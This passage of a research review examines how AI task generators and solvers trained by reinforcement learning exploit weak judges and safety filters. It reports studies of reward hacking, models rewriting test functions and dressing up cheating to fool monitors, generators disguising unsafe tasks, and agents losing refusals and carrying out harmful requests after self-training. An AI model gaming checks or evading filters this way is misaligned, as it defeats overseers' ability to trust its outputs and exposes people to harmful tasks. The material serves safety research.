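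The measurements fit this account, except that shared errors made the largest difference before training, when the panel accepted 44% of wrong answers instead of the 24% expected if the judges' errors were independent. After training, each judge accepted so many wrong answers that even a panel with independent errors would have accepted 47%, so most of the panel's failure came from the weakness of individual judges. But the individual rates had also risen for the two judges that played no part in the reward. Errors learned against one judge carried over strongly to Gemma and only weakly to Llama.

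Rewarding the model for satisfying all three judges raised the panel's false-pass rate from 41% to 73%, and raised the rate for a larger Qwen3 judge outside the panel from 56% to 85%. Rentschler and Roberts also tried a panel of four models, but accuracy still collapsed late in training. Giving the judge the true answer in 1% of its checks largely prevented the collapse.

These results continue an older line of work on reward models trained on human preferences. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao, Schulman and Hilton used a large reward model in place of human judgement and optimized text against smaller models trained to imitate it. As optimization continued, the large model's score for the text rose and then fell. Larger imitators trained on more data delayed the fall, while a penalty for moving away from the original model worked much like stopping early. *Scaling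 Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same effect in methods that train directly on preferred and rejected answers, as Zhou's did. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that the 2022 study gave no explicit law for how the effect depends on the amount of preference data. Coste and colleagues argued in 2023 that combining several reward models works well, but *Helping or Herding?* (2023), which used human preference data, found real exploits that survived. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) explains both outcomes. If the models' errors are independent and average out to zero, the shortfall shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$ for $n$ models, so four times as many models halve it. If the models share a bias, adding more of them does not remove it.

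### A judge that answers first

Zhou found a much more effective remedy than adding judges. When the judge was told to solve the problem itself before scoring, and to reject when unsure, its false-pass rate was still 0.719. Zhou then required the judge to write down its own answer before comparing, and accepted the model's answer only if the two matched. The false-pass rate fell to 0.012, or about one wrong answer in the sample of 128 problems. The judge could see the model's answer in both cases.

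A judge that works out its own answer accepts a wrong one only when it has made the same mistake. If its answer is independent, its false-pass rate cannot exceed its own error rate. The Qwen3 judge solved 93% of these problems when it worked alone, so its limit was 0.07. Its false-pass rate under the first instruction was 0.719, about ten times that limit, which suggests that the judge was influenced by the answer it was shown.

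When Zhou hid the model's answer from the judge altogether, the false-pass rate was about 0.01 on the full test set, and the judge still accepted 97% of right answers. When this version was used as the training reward, it accepted none of about 380 wrong answers, but it did not raise the model's accuracy at mathematics.

In the repeat with the Gemma model, some of the improvement could come from extra reasoning rather than from writing an answer first. The judge that solved problems for itself could reason before answering and use up to 2,048 tokens (roughly, word fragments), while the ordinary judge had 256.

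The remedy also requires a judge that can do the task. In the coding experiment, answering first reduced the gap from 0.38 to 0.23 for an 8-billion-parameter judge, but increased it from 0.59 to 0.64 for a 1.7-billion-parameter judge, whose own solutions were mostly wrong. The main mathematics experiment was favourable because its judge could solve nearly every problem, and the model it judged did badly only because Zhou had stopped it from reasoning. Judges of tasks at the edge of current ability would not have that advantage.

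### Which mistakes does training find?

A judge may have many weaknesses that a generator never finds. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, tested whether they could predict which one the model would exploit first during training. They started from 14 known kinds of response that some judges mark as correct even though they contain no real solution. For each kind, they calculated its *exposure*, which is how often the model produced it before training multiplied by how often the judge accepted it.

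Suppose a model writes 256 responses in each training step. One kind of bad response makes up 2% of them and the judge wrongly accepts it 60% of the time, so it is rewarded about three times per step. Another kind makes up only 0.1% but is accepted 90% of the time, so it is rewarded about once every four steps. The first kind should spread sooner, even though the judge is more likely to accept a response of the second kind.

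The experiments matched this prediction. In 12 of the 36 main runs, the model learned to exploit a weakness. The first weakness it exploited had the highest exposure in all 12 runs, but the highest acceptance rate in only 6. In four runs, Lyu and colleagues also imitated a repair by using a rule to block one kind of response. The model exploited another kind in all four, and in three it was the kind that exposure had predicted.

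The 1.5-billion-parameter model needed a lot of help, which is somewhat reassuring. It produced these responses only 19 times in 174,760 attempts, so the researchers first had to fine-tune it on data that contained them. Three control runs without this step showed no exploitation within 300 training steps. Runs against the strictest judge, which accepted each kind of response on at most 0.4% of problems, also showed none.

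Exploitation also occurred only on hard problems. The training algorithm compares eight attempts at the same problem and reinforces those that scored above the group's average. On a hard problem, an empty response that passes is often the only rewarded attempt, so it affects the model more. Generators that seek hard tasks may create similar conditions, because few honest proposals will earn a high reward.

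A safety filter's blind spot matters only once the generator sometimes proposes tasks that fall into it. A generator fine-tuned only on elementary exercises might never do so, while one with broad knowledge of code and security might do so from the start, though nobody has measured how often.

### From answers to unsafe tasks

Zhou's model wrote answers to fixed problems and was rewarded only for passing the judge, but it could rarely do so by finding the right answer. A generator rewarded only for passing a safety filter could easily write harmless tasks, which pass more reliably than unsafe ones, so this reward would do little to encourage unsafe tasks. *Filter evasion*, a change in the generator's output that raises its pass rate without making the tasks safer, therefore needs another reward that unsafe tasks satisfy better than harmless ones. Novelty, learnability or regret might be such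 a reward, as earlier sections explained, but Zhou's results cannot show whether they are.

The bound on the gap also applies to safety if $a$ is the share of safe proposals. If 98% of a generator's proposals are safe, at most 2% can be false passes, even with a useless filter. In Zhou's runs the corresponding limit hardly changed because accuracy hardly changed. A curriculum loop does not guarantee a stable limit, because a reward that favours hazardous tasks would lower the safe share and raise the limit as training went on.

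Having the judge answer first works less well for safety than for mathematics. A judge can solve a mathematics problem without seeing the proposed answer, but it cannot assess a task without seeing the task. Because a safety verdict is only yes or no, two judges who both misjudge an unsafe task necessarily agree that it is safe, whereas two solvers who both make mistakes will usually reach different wrong numbers. Zhou suggests that a judge could instead commit to a set of criteria, or to tests that a computer can run, but leaves this to future work. For example, a safety judge might list the skills that the solver should not acquire, and only then read the proposed task. Answering first is more directly useful for a validity filter that checks whether a task's reference answer is right.

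Safety judges share some blind spots. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared four judges with human labels on 6,642 responses to harmful requests. Many of the judges' accuracies were close to chance, and moving the threshold did not help much. On some types of request, the judges agreed almost unanimously on the wrong answer. Three of the judges were 51% to 59% accurate overall, but only 17% to 30% accurate on responses that all the other judges had misclassified. Their accuracy would not have dropped on those responses if the judges' errors had been independent.

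Those accuracies probably understate how well the judges would do in ordinary use, because people labelled only responses that a fifth judge had already called harmful, which left out most of the easy refusals. But a filter could face a similarly difficult mix of responses if its generator had been selected against a comparable judge.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* also shows how selecting responses by a safety judge's verdicts can select for the judge's mistakes. One attack makes up to 10,000 attempts at a request and keeps the response that a judge considers most likely to be harmful. It appeared to be the most successful attack on one of the models, but became the least successful once the researchers corrected for responses that people considered harmless. Because the attack selected for "harmful" verdicts, its errors were harmless responses judged harmful. A task generator behind a safety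 filter would instead accumulate harmful tasks judged safe, and the paper does not measure that kind of error under selection.

Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, trained models to answer harmless questions about images and refuse risky ones. Their simplest reward depended only on the form of the response and favoured refusals, so the trained models mostly refused too often. As the reward rose, the quality of the responses fell, according to a much larger model used as an auditor. The auditor classed 43% of the smallest model's responses to clear-cut items as exploiting the reward, and 48% of those to ambiguous items. This is modest evidence that such failures are more common near the boundary between safe and unsafe. With a reward that also compared responses with reference answers, the two figures fell to 26% and 31%.

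### The closest thing to a direct test

*EVOREFUSE* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a search for harmless requests that language models wrongly refuse, which comes close to the arrangement in question. In each round, GPT-4o writes variations on a request. GPT-4o also serves as the safety filter, discarding any variations it classifies as unsafe. The search scores the rest mainly by how likely a Llama model is to refuse them, and the best candidate usually becomes the starting point for the next round.

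This reward should push the search strongly toward dangerous requests that the filter passes by mistake, because a truly dangerous request is likely to be refused and so score well. The Llama model refused 65% of the search's final requests, compared with at most 14% of those in eight other collections made for the same purpose.

Three people then labelled the final requests. On average, they considered 93% safe, 5% debatable and 2% unsafe. In the other collections, between 86% and 97% were safe and between 1% and 6% were unsafe. The stronger search therefore did not visibly increase the share of unsafe requests. This is the best available evidence against the idea that a reward of this kind must fill a filter's output with requests it wrongly accepted.

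Several features of the search made that outcome more likely. GPT-4o was instructed to write harmless requests, and its weights never changed, so it could not learn across searches what the filter missed. Each search was short and compared few candidates per round. The labelled collection also contains only the 582 requests, out of an initial 800, that Wu and colleagues kept after safety filtering with GPT-4o. If that filtering was an extra check at the end, as their description suggests, the search may have let through more unsafe requests than the labels show. Without labels from earlier rounds, nobody can tell whether the unsafe share was rising.

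Research on trained task generators has not answered this question. In *Skill Self-Play* (2026), a generator earns reward only for tasks that pass a filter, but the filter checks whether the task is valid rather than safe. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a survey, describes systems that filter generated tasks by content, length, similarity, difficulty and answer consistency. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025) measures the safety of models trained on coding tasks they invented themselves, but those tasks had been checked for working code and learnability. *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity* (2026) warns that unsafe reasoning patterns could grow over successive rounds of self-play, but this concerns the solver's reasoning more than the tasks a filter accepts.

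Researchers could use existing methods to measure directly whether a generator learns to produce unsafe tasks that its safety filter accepts. They could train one generator behind a fixed filter, run another with frozen weights behind the same filter, and have people label samples of the accepted tasks from each at several points during training. If the unsafe share rose only for the trained generator, its training would be the likely cause.

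## Does training on self-generated tasks make models less safe?

In most published tests, models became less safe after training on tasks that AI systems had invented. The losses ranged from a few percentage points to nearly all of a model's refusals. The training itself may have weakened the models' tendency to refuse, or taught them to complete any request. Filter evasion is an unlikely explanation, because none of the AI systems is known to have had a filter for harmful tasks, and the tasks that researchers examined were harmless.

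### Absolute Zero before and after training

The most detailed results come from *Your Agent May Misevolve*. Shao, Ren and colleagues tested four models trained with Absolute Zero, a method in which one model writes programming exercises and solves them. They compared each model with its starting version on several collections of harmful requests. HarmBench, HEx-PHI and SALAD-Bench cover many kinds of harm. RedCode-Gen contains 160 requests for malware, and they used it only for the two models specialized in code. The table gives the share of responses that an automated judge considered safe or, for RedCode-Gen, the share of requests the model refused.

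| Model | HarmBench | HEx-PHI | SALAD-Bench | RedCode-Gen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General, 7 billion parameters | 64.0% → 59.5% | 59.0% → 56.3% | 75.4% → 69.2% | not tested |
| General, 14 billion | 64.8% → 57.0% | 70.3% → 58.7% | 78.2% → 70.8% | not tested |
| Coding, 7 billion | 70.5% → 63.5% | 70.0% → 59.3% | 82.1% → 72.7% | 31.3% → 0.6% |
| Coding, 14 billion | 66.5% → 60.8% | 55.3% → 45.0% | 73.4% → 67.7% | 32.5% → 5.0% |

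Every score fell. A single small drop on HarmBench could be chance, since it has only 400 requests and a fall from 64.0% to 59.5% is a difference of 18 answers. But SALAD-Bench has more than 21,000 requests, and every model's score on it fell by 5.7 to 9.4 points.

The largest change was on malware, where the smaller coding model went from refusing about 50 of the 160 requests to refusing one. The judge counted a response as a refusal only if the model clearly declined and wrote no code, so the other 159 responses may include broken or irrelevant programs.

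Some of the other declines may reflect greater skill. On HEx-PHI, the judge scored responses from 1 to 5, and a response counted as unsafe only if it scored 5, meaning it carried out the harmful instruction in full. A model that tried to help but did it badly would therefore pass as safe, and might fail the same test once training had made it more competent. Absolute Zero did make these models more competent, with the smaller coding model's score on a standard set of mathematics problems rising from 54.0% to 72.6%. The safety results don't show how much of the decline came from lost caution and how much from added skill.

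Shao and colleagues also ran the training themselves on two 7-billion-parameter models for 200 steps, testing them on HarmBench every 10 steps. The share of safe answers drifted down over the run, which suggests the damage builds up gradually.

### Agents that train on generated tasks

The same study covers two systems that train agents, models that act through software. AgentGen uses language models to invent environments and planning tasks, then trains an agent on solutions to those tasks. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model trained this way behaved safely less often on Agent-SafetyBench, a set of 2,000 test cases.

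SEAgent operates a computer through its screen and trains on increasingly difficult tasks, which a generator creates based on what the agent can and cannot yet do. The researchers tested the agent in 140 risky situations before and after this training. The share in which it completed an unsafe action rose from 39.5% to 55.3%. For phishing websites, the share rose from 18.2% to 71.4%, while for CAPTCHA tests it fell from 44.4% to 12.5%. The figures for single categories are rough because the 140 cases are spread over ten categories.

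Greater skill probably contributed here too, because the agent's success rate on ordinary word-processing tasks rose from 4.4% to 31.8%. However, a GPT-4o judge found that the agent also attempted unsafe actions more often in most categories, whether or not they succeeded. In one example, a user wanted to insert a horrifying picture into an ordinary video to frighten viewers. The original agent refused harmful requests of this kind, but the trained agent opened an image editor and started work.

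### Did the models have much safety to lose?

The Absolute Zero models started as base models, which have learned to continue text but have had little training to refuse harmful requests. Before self-training, the two coding models refused fewer than a third of the malware requests. The study might therefore show only that weak and accidental caution is easy to remove.

Safety also fell in models with proper safety training, which largely answers this objection. In *Safe Evolution with Circuit Anchors*, Liu, Fu and Ho (2026) started with three instruction-tuned models of 1 to 4 billion parameters, which refused 96% to 99% of harmful requests. They trained each model for 500 steps with Absolute Zero and, separately, with EVOL-RL, another method that uses self-generated problems. Refusal rates fell by about 15 to 20 percentage points in the first 200 steps and ended at around 70% to 75%. These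 drops were larger than those of the base models on the broad safety tests, though the tests differ. All three models are small, but safety also fell in AgentGen's much larger instruction-tuned Llama model.

### The "uh-oh moment"

Zhao and colleagues, who developed Absolute Zero, published one example of the worrying reasoning they saw in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. At training step 132, while inventing an exercise, the model planned an "absolutely ludicrous and convoluted" Python function. Its stated aim was to "outsmart all these groups of intelligent machines and less intelligent humans". The researchers called this an "uh-oh moment".

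The model's instructions explain much of this. Zhao and colleagues told it to write a program that requires deep reasoning, described the exercise as an I.Q. test and called the solver a "test subject". A plan to outsmart the solver is an exaggerated version of that assignment. They report that such passages appeared occasionally, but they give no count and no comparison with the model before training, so this example can't show whether self-training made such reasoning more common.

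*Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity* quotes the same passage to support its warning about self-play, but reports no measurements. The passage is also barely relevant to filters, because the task it describes is a puzzle about a Python function, which a safety filter should accept.

### Losing caution through harmless experience

Agents can become less safe even when their weights never change. In *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied agents that save short lessons from past tasks and see up to three relevant ones when they start a new task. All the lessons came from harmless tasks, such as finding information on websites or doing simulated household chores.

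The researchers then gave seven models harmful requests from three test sets. The share of requests that the agents carried out rose in all 21 comparisons. On a set of browser tasks, for example, it rose from 37% to 50% for GPT-4o and from 17% to 23% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. In a second version of the experiment, where the agent kept adding lessons as it worked, GPT-4o carried out 51%. It carried out only 38% when the researchers replaced the lessons with extra instructions of the same length, so the longer prompt did not cause the increase.

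They also read cases in which the lessons had turned a safe response into an unsafe one. In most of these, the lessons gave steps for completing a task but included nothing about when to stop. The rest, which made up as much as 39% of cases for one model, reflect added skill more than lost caution, because the lessons had mainly fixed formatting errors that had kept the agent from finishing the task.

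Shao and colleagues found a larger effect in a coding agent built on a 480-billion-parameter model. After the agent went through three rounds of saving lessons from ordinary software repairs, its refusal rate for malware requests fell from 99.4% to 54.4%. The attack success rate rose from 0.6% to 20.6%, an increase less than half as large as the drop in refusals.

The agents in these experiments did not invent their own tasks, as they would in a curriculum loop. But they became less safe after learning only from harmless tasks, so a similar decline in a curriculum loop would not prove that unsafe tasks got in.

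### Can filter evasion explain the declines?

Filter evasion requires a filter and unsafe tasks that get past it. Absolute Zero's list of forbidden modules is not a filter of this kind, and Shao and colleagues describe no safety filter in AgentGen or SEAgent. They examined the exercises and solutions from Absolute Zero's training and found ordinary coding tasks with no explicitly harmful content. They do not say how they searched, so they could have missed a few subtler examples.

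Another experiment suggests that the generator's reward was not needed for the decline. The researchers collected the exercises that the 7-billion-parameter coding model had solved correctly during self-play, then trained a fresh copy of the original model to imitate the solutions. The copy gave safe answers to 52.25% of requests, compared with 63.5% for the self-play model and 70.5% for the original, so its safety fell more than twice as far as the self-play model's. The generator's reward had influenced which exercises were created, but it was not used to train the copy.

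Shao and colleagues conclude that the pressure to perform well on the task may be a primary cause. A simpler explanation, that long training on narrow, harmless material weakens refusals, fits the result at least as well. The study made a single comparison on one model, and imitation may have changed the weights more than self-play did.

### Forgetting or rewarded compliance?

Forgetting would occur if the updates that improve a model's coding also disturbed the parts of the network that produce refusals. Nothing in Absolute Zero's reward would restore them, and its training lacks the common penalty for moving too far from the starting model.

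Liu and colleagues provide the best evidence for forgetting. They identified the internal features that contributed most to refusals, less than 2% of the total, and penalized changes to those features during self-training. The models kept more of their refusals and lost little capability, although the method for generating tasks and the reward for solving them were unchanged. This result would be expected if changes in those features had caused much of the decline.

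Apart from causing forgetting, training may make a model less safe by rewarding compliance. The solver earns reward for answering and never for declining, so it may learn to attempt everything. Harmless exercises prompt few refusals for training to discourage, so the habit would have to spread from ordinary requests to harmful ones. The experiments with saved lessons show that something similar can happen: examples of completed work made the agents more willing to act on harmful requests. Forgetting cannot explain those results, since the weights never changed.

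The effect can be much stronger when breaking a rule earns more reward. *Shortcuts and Boundaries* (2026) describes tasks that limited what the model could use but that it could complete within those limits. Before training, the model completed the tasks within the limits in 72.9% of attempts. After training that rewarded only task completion, the figure fell to 25.0%. When violations reduced the reward, it rose to 91.7%, and the model also got more legitimate work done than before training. A filter that checked only the task descriptions would not have rejected any of these tasks, because the harm was in how the model completed them.

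Neither process needs harmful tasks in the curriculum, unlike the tendency of a learnability reward to treat inconsistent refusals as partial skill.

Forgetting and rewarded compliance may both contribute to the decline in safety, and current studies do not show how much each matters. *SEABench* (2026) found self-improving agents much more vulnerable than matching agents that did not change, but it attributes the failures to the self-improvement process as a whole. However, *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff* (2025) concludes that reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers can improve reasoning without making a model less safe. Training details, such as a penalty for moving away from the starting model, may therefore make a large difference.

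A model could lose its refusals through training on harmless exercises, which even a perfect task filter would pass. If a model becomes less safe while training on filtered tasks, its developers would therefore need to train a second copy on tasks known to be harmless. Only the difference between the two declines in safety would be evidence that the filter had let unsafe tasks through.

### Does the damage carry into the next round?

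Absolute Zero's generator and solver share weights, so a model that has become less cautious also writes the next tasks. If the same model also filtered the tasks for safety, the filter might become more lenient as the solver refused less.

The survey *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (2026) argues that a model could pass a safety check after every round and still become unsafe over many rounds. For example, a check that allows the safety score to fall by one point per round would allow a 20-point fall over 20 rounds. Some experimental evidence comes from *Practice Makes Unsafe* (2026), which found that an agent can complete a task unsafely, save the method as a reusable skill and spread the flaw to later work.

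However, no known study shows that a model weakened by self-training writes more harmful tasks or wrongly accepts more of them. The Absolute Zero exercises that Shao and colleagues examined were harmless, even though the model that wrote them had almost stopped refusing malware requests.

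## How should the filter enter the generator's reward?

Developers should block rejected tasks from the solver whatever reward they choose, because no reward tested so far makes the filter unnecessary. Penalizing rejection makes the generator propose fewer tasks that the filter catches, but it also gives the generator more incentive to disguise unsafe tasks. Leaving the filter out of the reward removes that incentive, but gives the filter more unsafe proposals to catch. In a test on chat answers, a reward for staying away from the filter's threshold came with less harmful output, though much of the gain may have come from another part of the reward.

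### One batch under six rewards

Suppose the generator proposes eight coding tasks, and the filter rejects any that score above 0.5. Each task also has a usefulness between 0 and 1, representing novelty, learnability or a mixture. Many training algorithms subtract the batch's average reward from each task's reward, then make tasks with positive results more likely and tasks with negative results less likely. The table shows each task's result under six reward designs. Asterisks mark unsafe tasks.

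| Task | Filter score | Usefulness | Filter applied after the update | Rejected tasks dropped | Rejected tasks get 0 | Rejected tasks get −1 | Usefulness × (1 − score) | Usefulness + distance from 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sort a list | 0.02 | 0.1 | −0.50 | −0.43 | −0.30 | −0.05 | −0.27 | −0.32 |
| Parse a log file | 0.05 | 0.4 | −0.20 | −0.13 | 0.00 | +0.25 | +0.01 | −0.05 |
| Schedule jobs | 0.10 | 0.6 | 0.00 | +0.07 | +0.20 | +0.45 | +0.17 | +0.10 |
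| Find open ports | 0.40 | 0.6 | 0.00 | +0.07 | +0.20 | +0.45 | −0.01 | −0.20 |
| Encrypting backup* | 0.48 | 0.7 | +0.10 | +0.17 | +0.30 | +0.55 | 0.00 | −0.18 |
| Password guesser* | 0.55 | 0.8 | +0.20 | none | −0.40 | −1.15 | −0.01 | −0.05 |
| Ransomware* | 0.95 | 0.8 | +0.20 | none | −0.40 | −1.15 | −0.33 | +0.35 |
| Unfamiliar attack* | 0.02 | 0.8 | +0.20 | +0.27 | +0.40 | +0.65 | +0.42 | +0.38 |

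The unfamiliar attack has the highest result in every design, though it ties with two other tasks in the first. The filter gives it the same score as sorting a list, so no formula can use that score to separate the two.

If the filter acts only after the generator's update, the generator learns nothing about it. All four unsafe tasks become more likely because they are useful. To measure how learnable the rejected tasks are, the system would also have to let the solver attempt them without training on the attempts.

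If the generator proposes more unsafe tasks, a larger share of the accepted tasks will be unsafe, even if the filter stays equally accurate. Suppose the filter catches 98% of unsafe tasks and passes 95% of safe ones. If 50 of 1,000 proposals are unsafe, one gets through, which is about 0.1% of the accepted tasks. If the generator drifts until 800 are unsafe, 16 get through, or about 8% of the accepted tasks.

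Giving rejected tasks zero reward is enough to reveal the threshold. Because the average reward is 0.4, zero acts as a penalty. The encrypting backup and the password guesser differ little in usefulness or filter score, but one gets +0.30 and the other −0.40 relative to that average. Over many such pairs, the generator becomes more likely to propose tasks that score just below 0.5 and less likely to propose those just above, even though it never sees a score.

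Suppose this cuts the unsafe proposals to 100 in 1,000, but the filter now catches only 60% of them because the generator has learned what passes. About 4.5% of accepted tasks are then unsafe, down from 8%. If the filter caught only 20%, the figure would be about 8.6%, slightly worse than before. Choosing between the two designs requires measuring both how many unsafe tasks the generator proposes and how many of them pass.

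Dropping rejected tasks from the update falls between these designs. The update doesn't directly discourage the password guesser, but it still rewards similar tasks that the filter accepts. *CompassPlay* drops tasks of unsuitable difficulty from the generator's batch in its theorem experiments and gives them a fixed penalty in its coding experiments.

### What a penalty changes

A penalty makes the generator more cautious when it cannot predict the filter's verdict. Suppose it can propose a safe task worth $v$, or a riskier one worth $u$ that passes with probability $q$ and costs $c$ if rejected. The riskier task pays better if

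$$q > \frac{v+c}{u+c}.$$

With $u = 0.8$ and $v = 0.6$, the riskier task needs a 75% chance of passing if rejection earns 0, and an 89% chance if rejection earns $-1$, as it does in Zhao and colleagues' system.

But the penalty also increases how much the generator gains by getting past the filter. If rewording the riskier task raises its chance of passing from 75% to 95%, the expected reward rises by 0.16 without a penalty and by 0.36 with one. The generator gets this increase whether the new wording makes the task safer or only makes it look safer.

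Large penalties can also raise the scores of dull tasks. In the table, the score for sorting a list rises from −0.50 when the filter is outside the reward to −0.05 when the penalty for rejection is 1. If more of the batch were rejected, the score would become positive and the generator would start to favour trivial exercises.

### Multiplying by a safety score

Multiplying usefulness by one minus the filter score makes the reward fall gradually as the score rises, instead of dropping suddenly at the threshold. The reward for the encrypting backup falls from +0.30 to about zero, and scheduling jobs becomes the highest-reward task among those the filter judges correctly.

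OpenAI used a reward of this form to train GPT-5 to answer sensitive questions. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes the reward as $r = h \times s$, where $h$ is helpfulness and $s$ is safety, both between 0 and 1. A serious violation has $s = 0$ and earns nothing, however helpful it is, while a minor one earns part of the reward. A refusal can still score well if it offers a useful alternative. In a controlled comparison, a model trained this way gave safer answers to dual-use questions (those with both legitimate and harmful uses) than a model trained to refuse, and it was more helpful.

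However, multiplying usefulness by a safety factor does not guarantee a margin below the filter's threshold. If usefulness equals hazard $h$ and the filter measures hazard perfectly, the reward is $h(1-h)$, which peaks at the threshold of 0.5. Squaring the safety factor, $1-h$, moves the peak to one third. A designer therefore needs to know how quickly usefulness rises with hazard before choosing how steep to make the safety factor.

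A graded reward also lets the generator gain by disguising a task at any score. With a simple cutoff, a misleading comment that lowers the encrypting backup's score from 0.48 to 0.20 adds no reward, because the task already passes. With multiplication, the same comment raises the reward from 0.36 to 0.56. Multiplication had no visible effect of this kind in the theorem-proving system that Bailey and colleagues built, but they had fitted their judge's rubric to flaws they found in a test run.

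### Stronger signals suppress more and teach more

Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) compared several of these designs in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model on programming problems with a loophole that let it pass by rewriting the function that runs the tests. The monitor for this cheating was either a probe, which is a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations, or a larger language model acting as judge. The monitored model solved tasks rather than inventing them, but like a task generator, it could earn reward either honestly or by getting past a check. The researchers ran each version ten times.

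They tested three ways of using the monitor's score: dropping flagged responses from training, subtracting a fixed penalty, and subtracting a penalty proportional to the score. They also varied the size of the penalty and the monitor's threshold. The model cheated less when the monitor made up more of the reward (a correlation of −0.65). When the monitor was a probe, giving it a larger share of the reward also led the model to change its activations more in ways that lowered the probe's score, though this relationship was weak (an absolute correlation of 0.24). Small or infrequent penalties did not stop the cheating at all, and the model continued to incur them.

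The model trained against the judge learned to present its cheating better. With a monitor, 29% of cheating responses ended with an explanation of the code, compared with 5% without one. A task generator might similarly learn to give a dangerous request a reassuring purpose.

A large proportional penalty caused a different failure. When the penalty was twice the reward for a correct solution, 40% of runs collapsed into useless answers, such as a program that only prints "Hello, world!". These answers earned little reward, but the monitor did not flag them.

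Dropping responses that the probe flagged kept the model from altering its activations to fool the probe, but the model still learned to cheat in ways the probe had missed from the start. Dropping responses that the judge flagged brought no benefit. Even with a perfect monitor, which dropped every response that met the researchers' definition of cheating, four of ten runs learned to cheat. The definition covered only responses that rewrote the tests without correctly solving the problem. Responses that rewrote the tests and also solved the problem stayed in training and earned full reward, so the model got into the habit of rewriting the tests. A generator could drift towards ransomware in the same way if harmless tasks that resemble it kept earning reward.

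A monitor's accuracy before training did not reliably predict how well it would hold up. Wong and colleagues simulated monitors that made random mistakes, and those with 70% or 90% accuracy did at least as well as real monitors of equal or higher accuracy. Random mistakes give the model no pattern to exploit. Cheating also depended on how often correct solutions earned reward. On easier problems, where they did so more often, the model learned to cheat in 60% of unmonitored runs, compared with all of them on the hard set. This matches the inequality above, since a larger $v$ makes the risky option less attractive. A generator with plenty of well-rewarded harmless tasks should gain less from trying to get harmful ones past its filter.

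### Can a good reward replace the filter?

Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026), in *Survive or Collapse*, separated the filter's effect from the reward's in a system modelled on Absolute Zero. Their filter admitted a program only if it ran successfully and gave the same output twice. They combined it with different rewards for the generator and solver, some based on true program outputs and others on the model's own claims or on agreement among its answers.

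With the filter, all three reward combinations tested raised accuracy at predicting program outputs from about 14% to between 67% and 71%. Without it, all four ended below 1%. More accurate rewards did not prevent this collapse, because many of the unfiltered programs had no single right output. When the solver's reward depended only on agreement among its answers, basing the generator's reward on true outputs sped up the collapse.

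Small leaks in the filter did less damage than large ones, but they still did some. Letting in 5% of the programs that failed the check barely changed final accuracy, but it made the solver's training reward a much worse guide to correctness. Raising the leak from 20% to 40% cut accuracy from 65% to 0.4%. When training started with a strict filter and a 5% leak was introduced after 150 steps, accuracy at step 450 was 42%, compared with 67% when the filter stayed strict.

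This is strong evidence for keeping a hard filter, whatever the reward, when training would otherwise include many broken tasks. It is weaker evidence about safety filters, because running a program twice is a fairly reliable check, unlike a safety classifier's verdict, and because well-formed malware exercises would not make a solver's accuracy collapse.

### Boundary Guidance

The last column of the table follows *Don't Walk the Line* (Ball and Haupt, 2026), which proposes a reward designed to keep a model's output away from its filter's threshold. Ball and Haupt studied chat models whose answers pass through a safety classifier, which replaces those it flags as unsafe with a refusal. Developers often train such a model to have fewer answers blocked. Ball and Haupt argue that this pushes answers to just below the threshold, where the classifier makes most of its mistakes. Their method,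 Boundary Guidance, rewards answers with classifier scores far from the threshold in either direction.

The argument rests on a short theorem. Let $t$ be an answer's score, with higher scores for less safe answers, and let $\tau$ be the threshold. $U_0(t)$ is the value of showing an answer with that score, and $U_1(t)$ is the value of blocking it. The theorem assumes that showing never becomes more valuable as the score rises, that blocking never becomes less valuable, and that the two are equal at $\tau$. The system takes the better option, so its value is

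$$U(t) = \max\{U_0(t), U_1(t)\}.$$

Below the threshold $\tau$, showing is at least as good as blocking, and the value of showing falls or stays level as $t$ rises toward $\tau$. Above $\tau$, blocking is at least as good as showing, and the value of blocking rises or stays level as $t$ increases. The system's value is therefore lowest at $\tau$.

For example, suppose $t$ is the probability that an answer is unsafe. Showing a safe answer or blocking an unsafe one scores 1, and either mistake scores $-1$. Showing then scores $1-2t$ on average, and blocking scores $2t-1$. If the system picks the better action, its average score is twice the distance between $t$ and the threshold of 0.5, which is 0.96 when $t$ is 0.02 or 0.98 and 0 when $t$ is 0.5.

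Ball and Haupt turned this into the reward

$$R = u + |t - 0.5|,$$

where $u$ is a reward model's score for the answer's usefulness and $t$ comes from Llama Guard 2, a safety classifier with 8 billion parameters. They trained four models on 7,880 prompts: 4,000 jailbreaks (attempts to trick a model into harmful answers), 3,000 ordinary instructions and 880 harmful questions. GPT-4.1 then rated the output of the whole system, including the filter, for helpfulness from 1 to 4 and harmfulness from 0 to 3. A blocked answer got the lowest score on both scales.

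| Model | Helpfulness before → after | Harmfulness before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion parameters | 2.13 → 2.26 | 0.27 → 0.17 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 2.72 → 2.75 | 0.19 → 0.04 |
| Gemma 2, 9 billion | 2.63 → 2.66 | 0.07 → 0.04 |
| Qwen2.5, 14 billion | 2.77 → 2.71 | 0.14 → 0.03 |

Harmfulness fell for every model. Helpfulness rose for the smallest model and changed little for the others, and the changes for the 7- and 14-billion-parameter models were not statistically significant.

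### How much did distance from the threshold contribute?

The reward for usefulness may explain much of the improvement. When Ball and Haupt trained the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on usefulness alone, it reached a harmfulness of 0.03 and a helpfulness of 2.76, practically the same as with the full reward. For the 14-billion-parameter model, usefulness alone gave a harmfulness of 0.05 and slightly better helpfulness. Adding the distance term clearly helped only Gemma, lowering its harmfulness from 0.11 to 0.04.

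The distance term can also work alone, without any reward for usefulness. Trained this way, the three larger models became less harmful and stayed about as helpful, but the smallest learned to refuse almost everything. When the researchers repeated this version on the 7-billion-parameter model with another training algorithm, PPO, harmfulness fell only from 0.19 to 0.16, which could be chance. They ran each version once.

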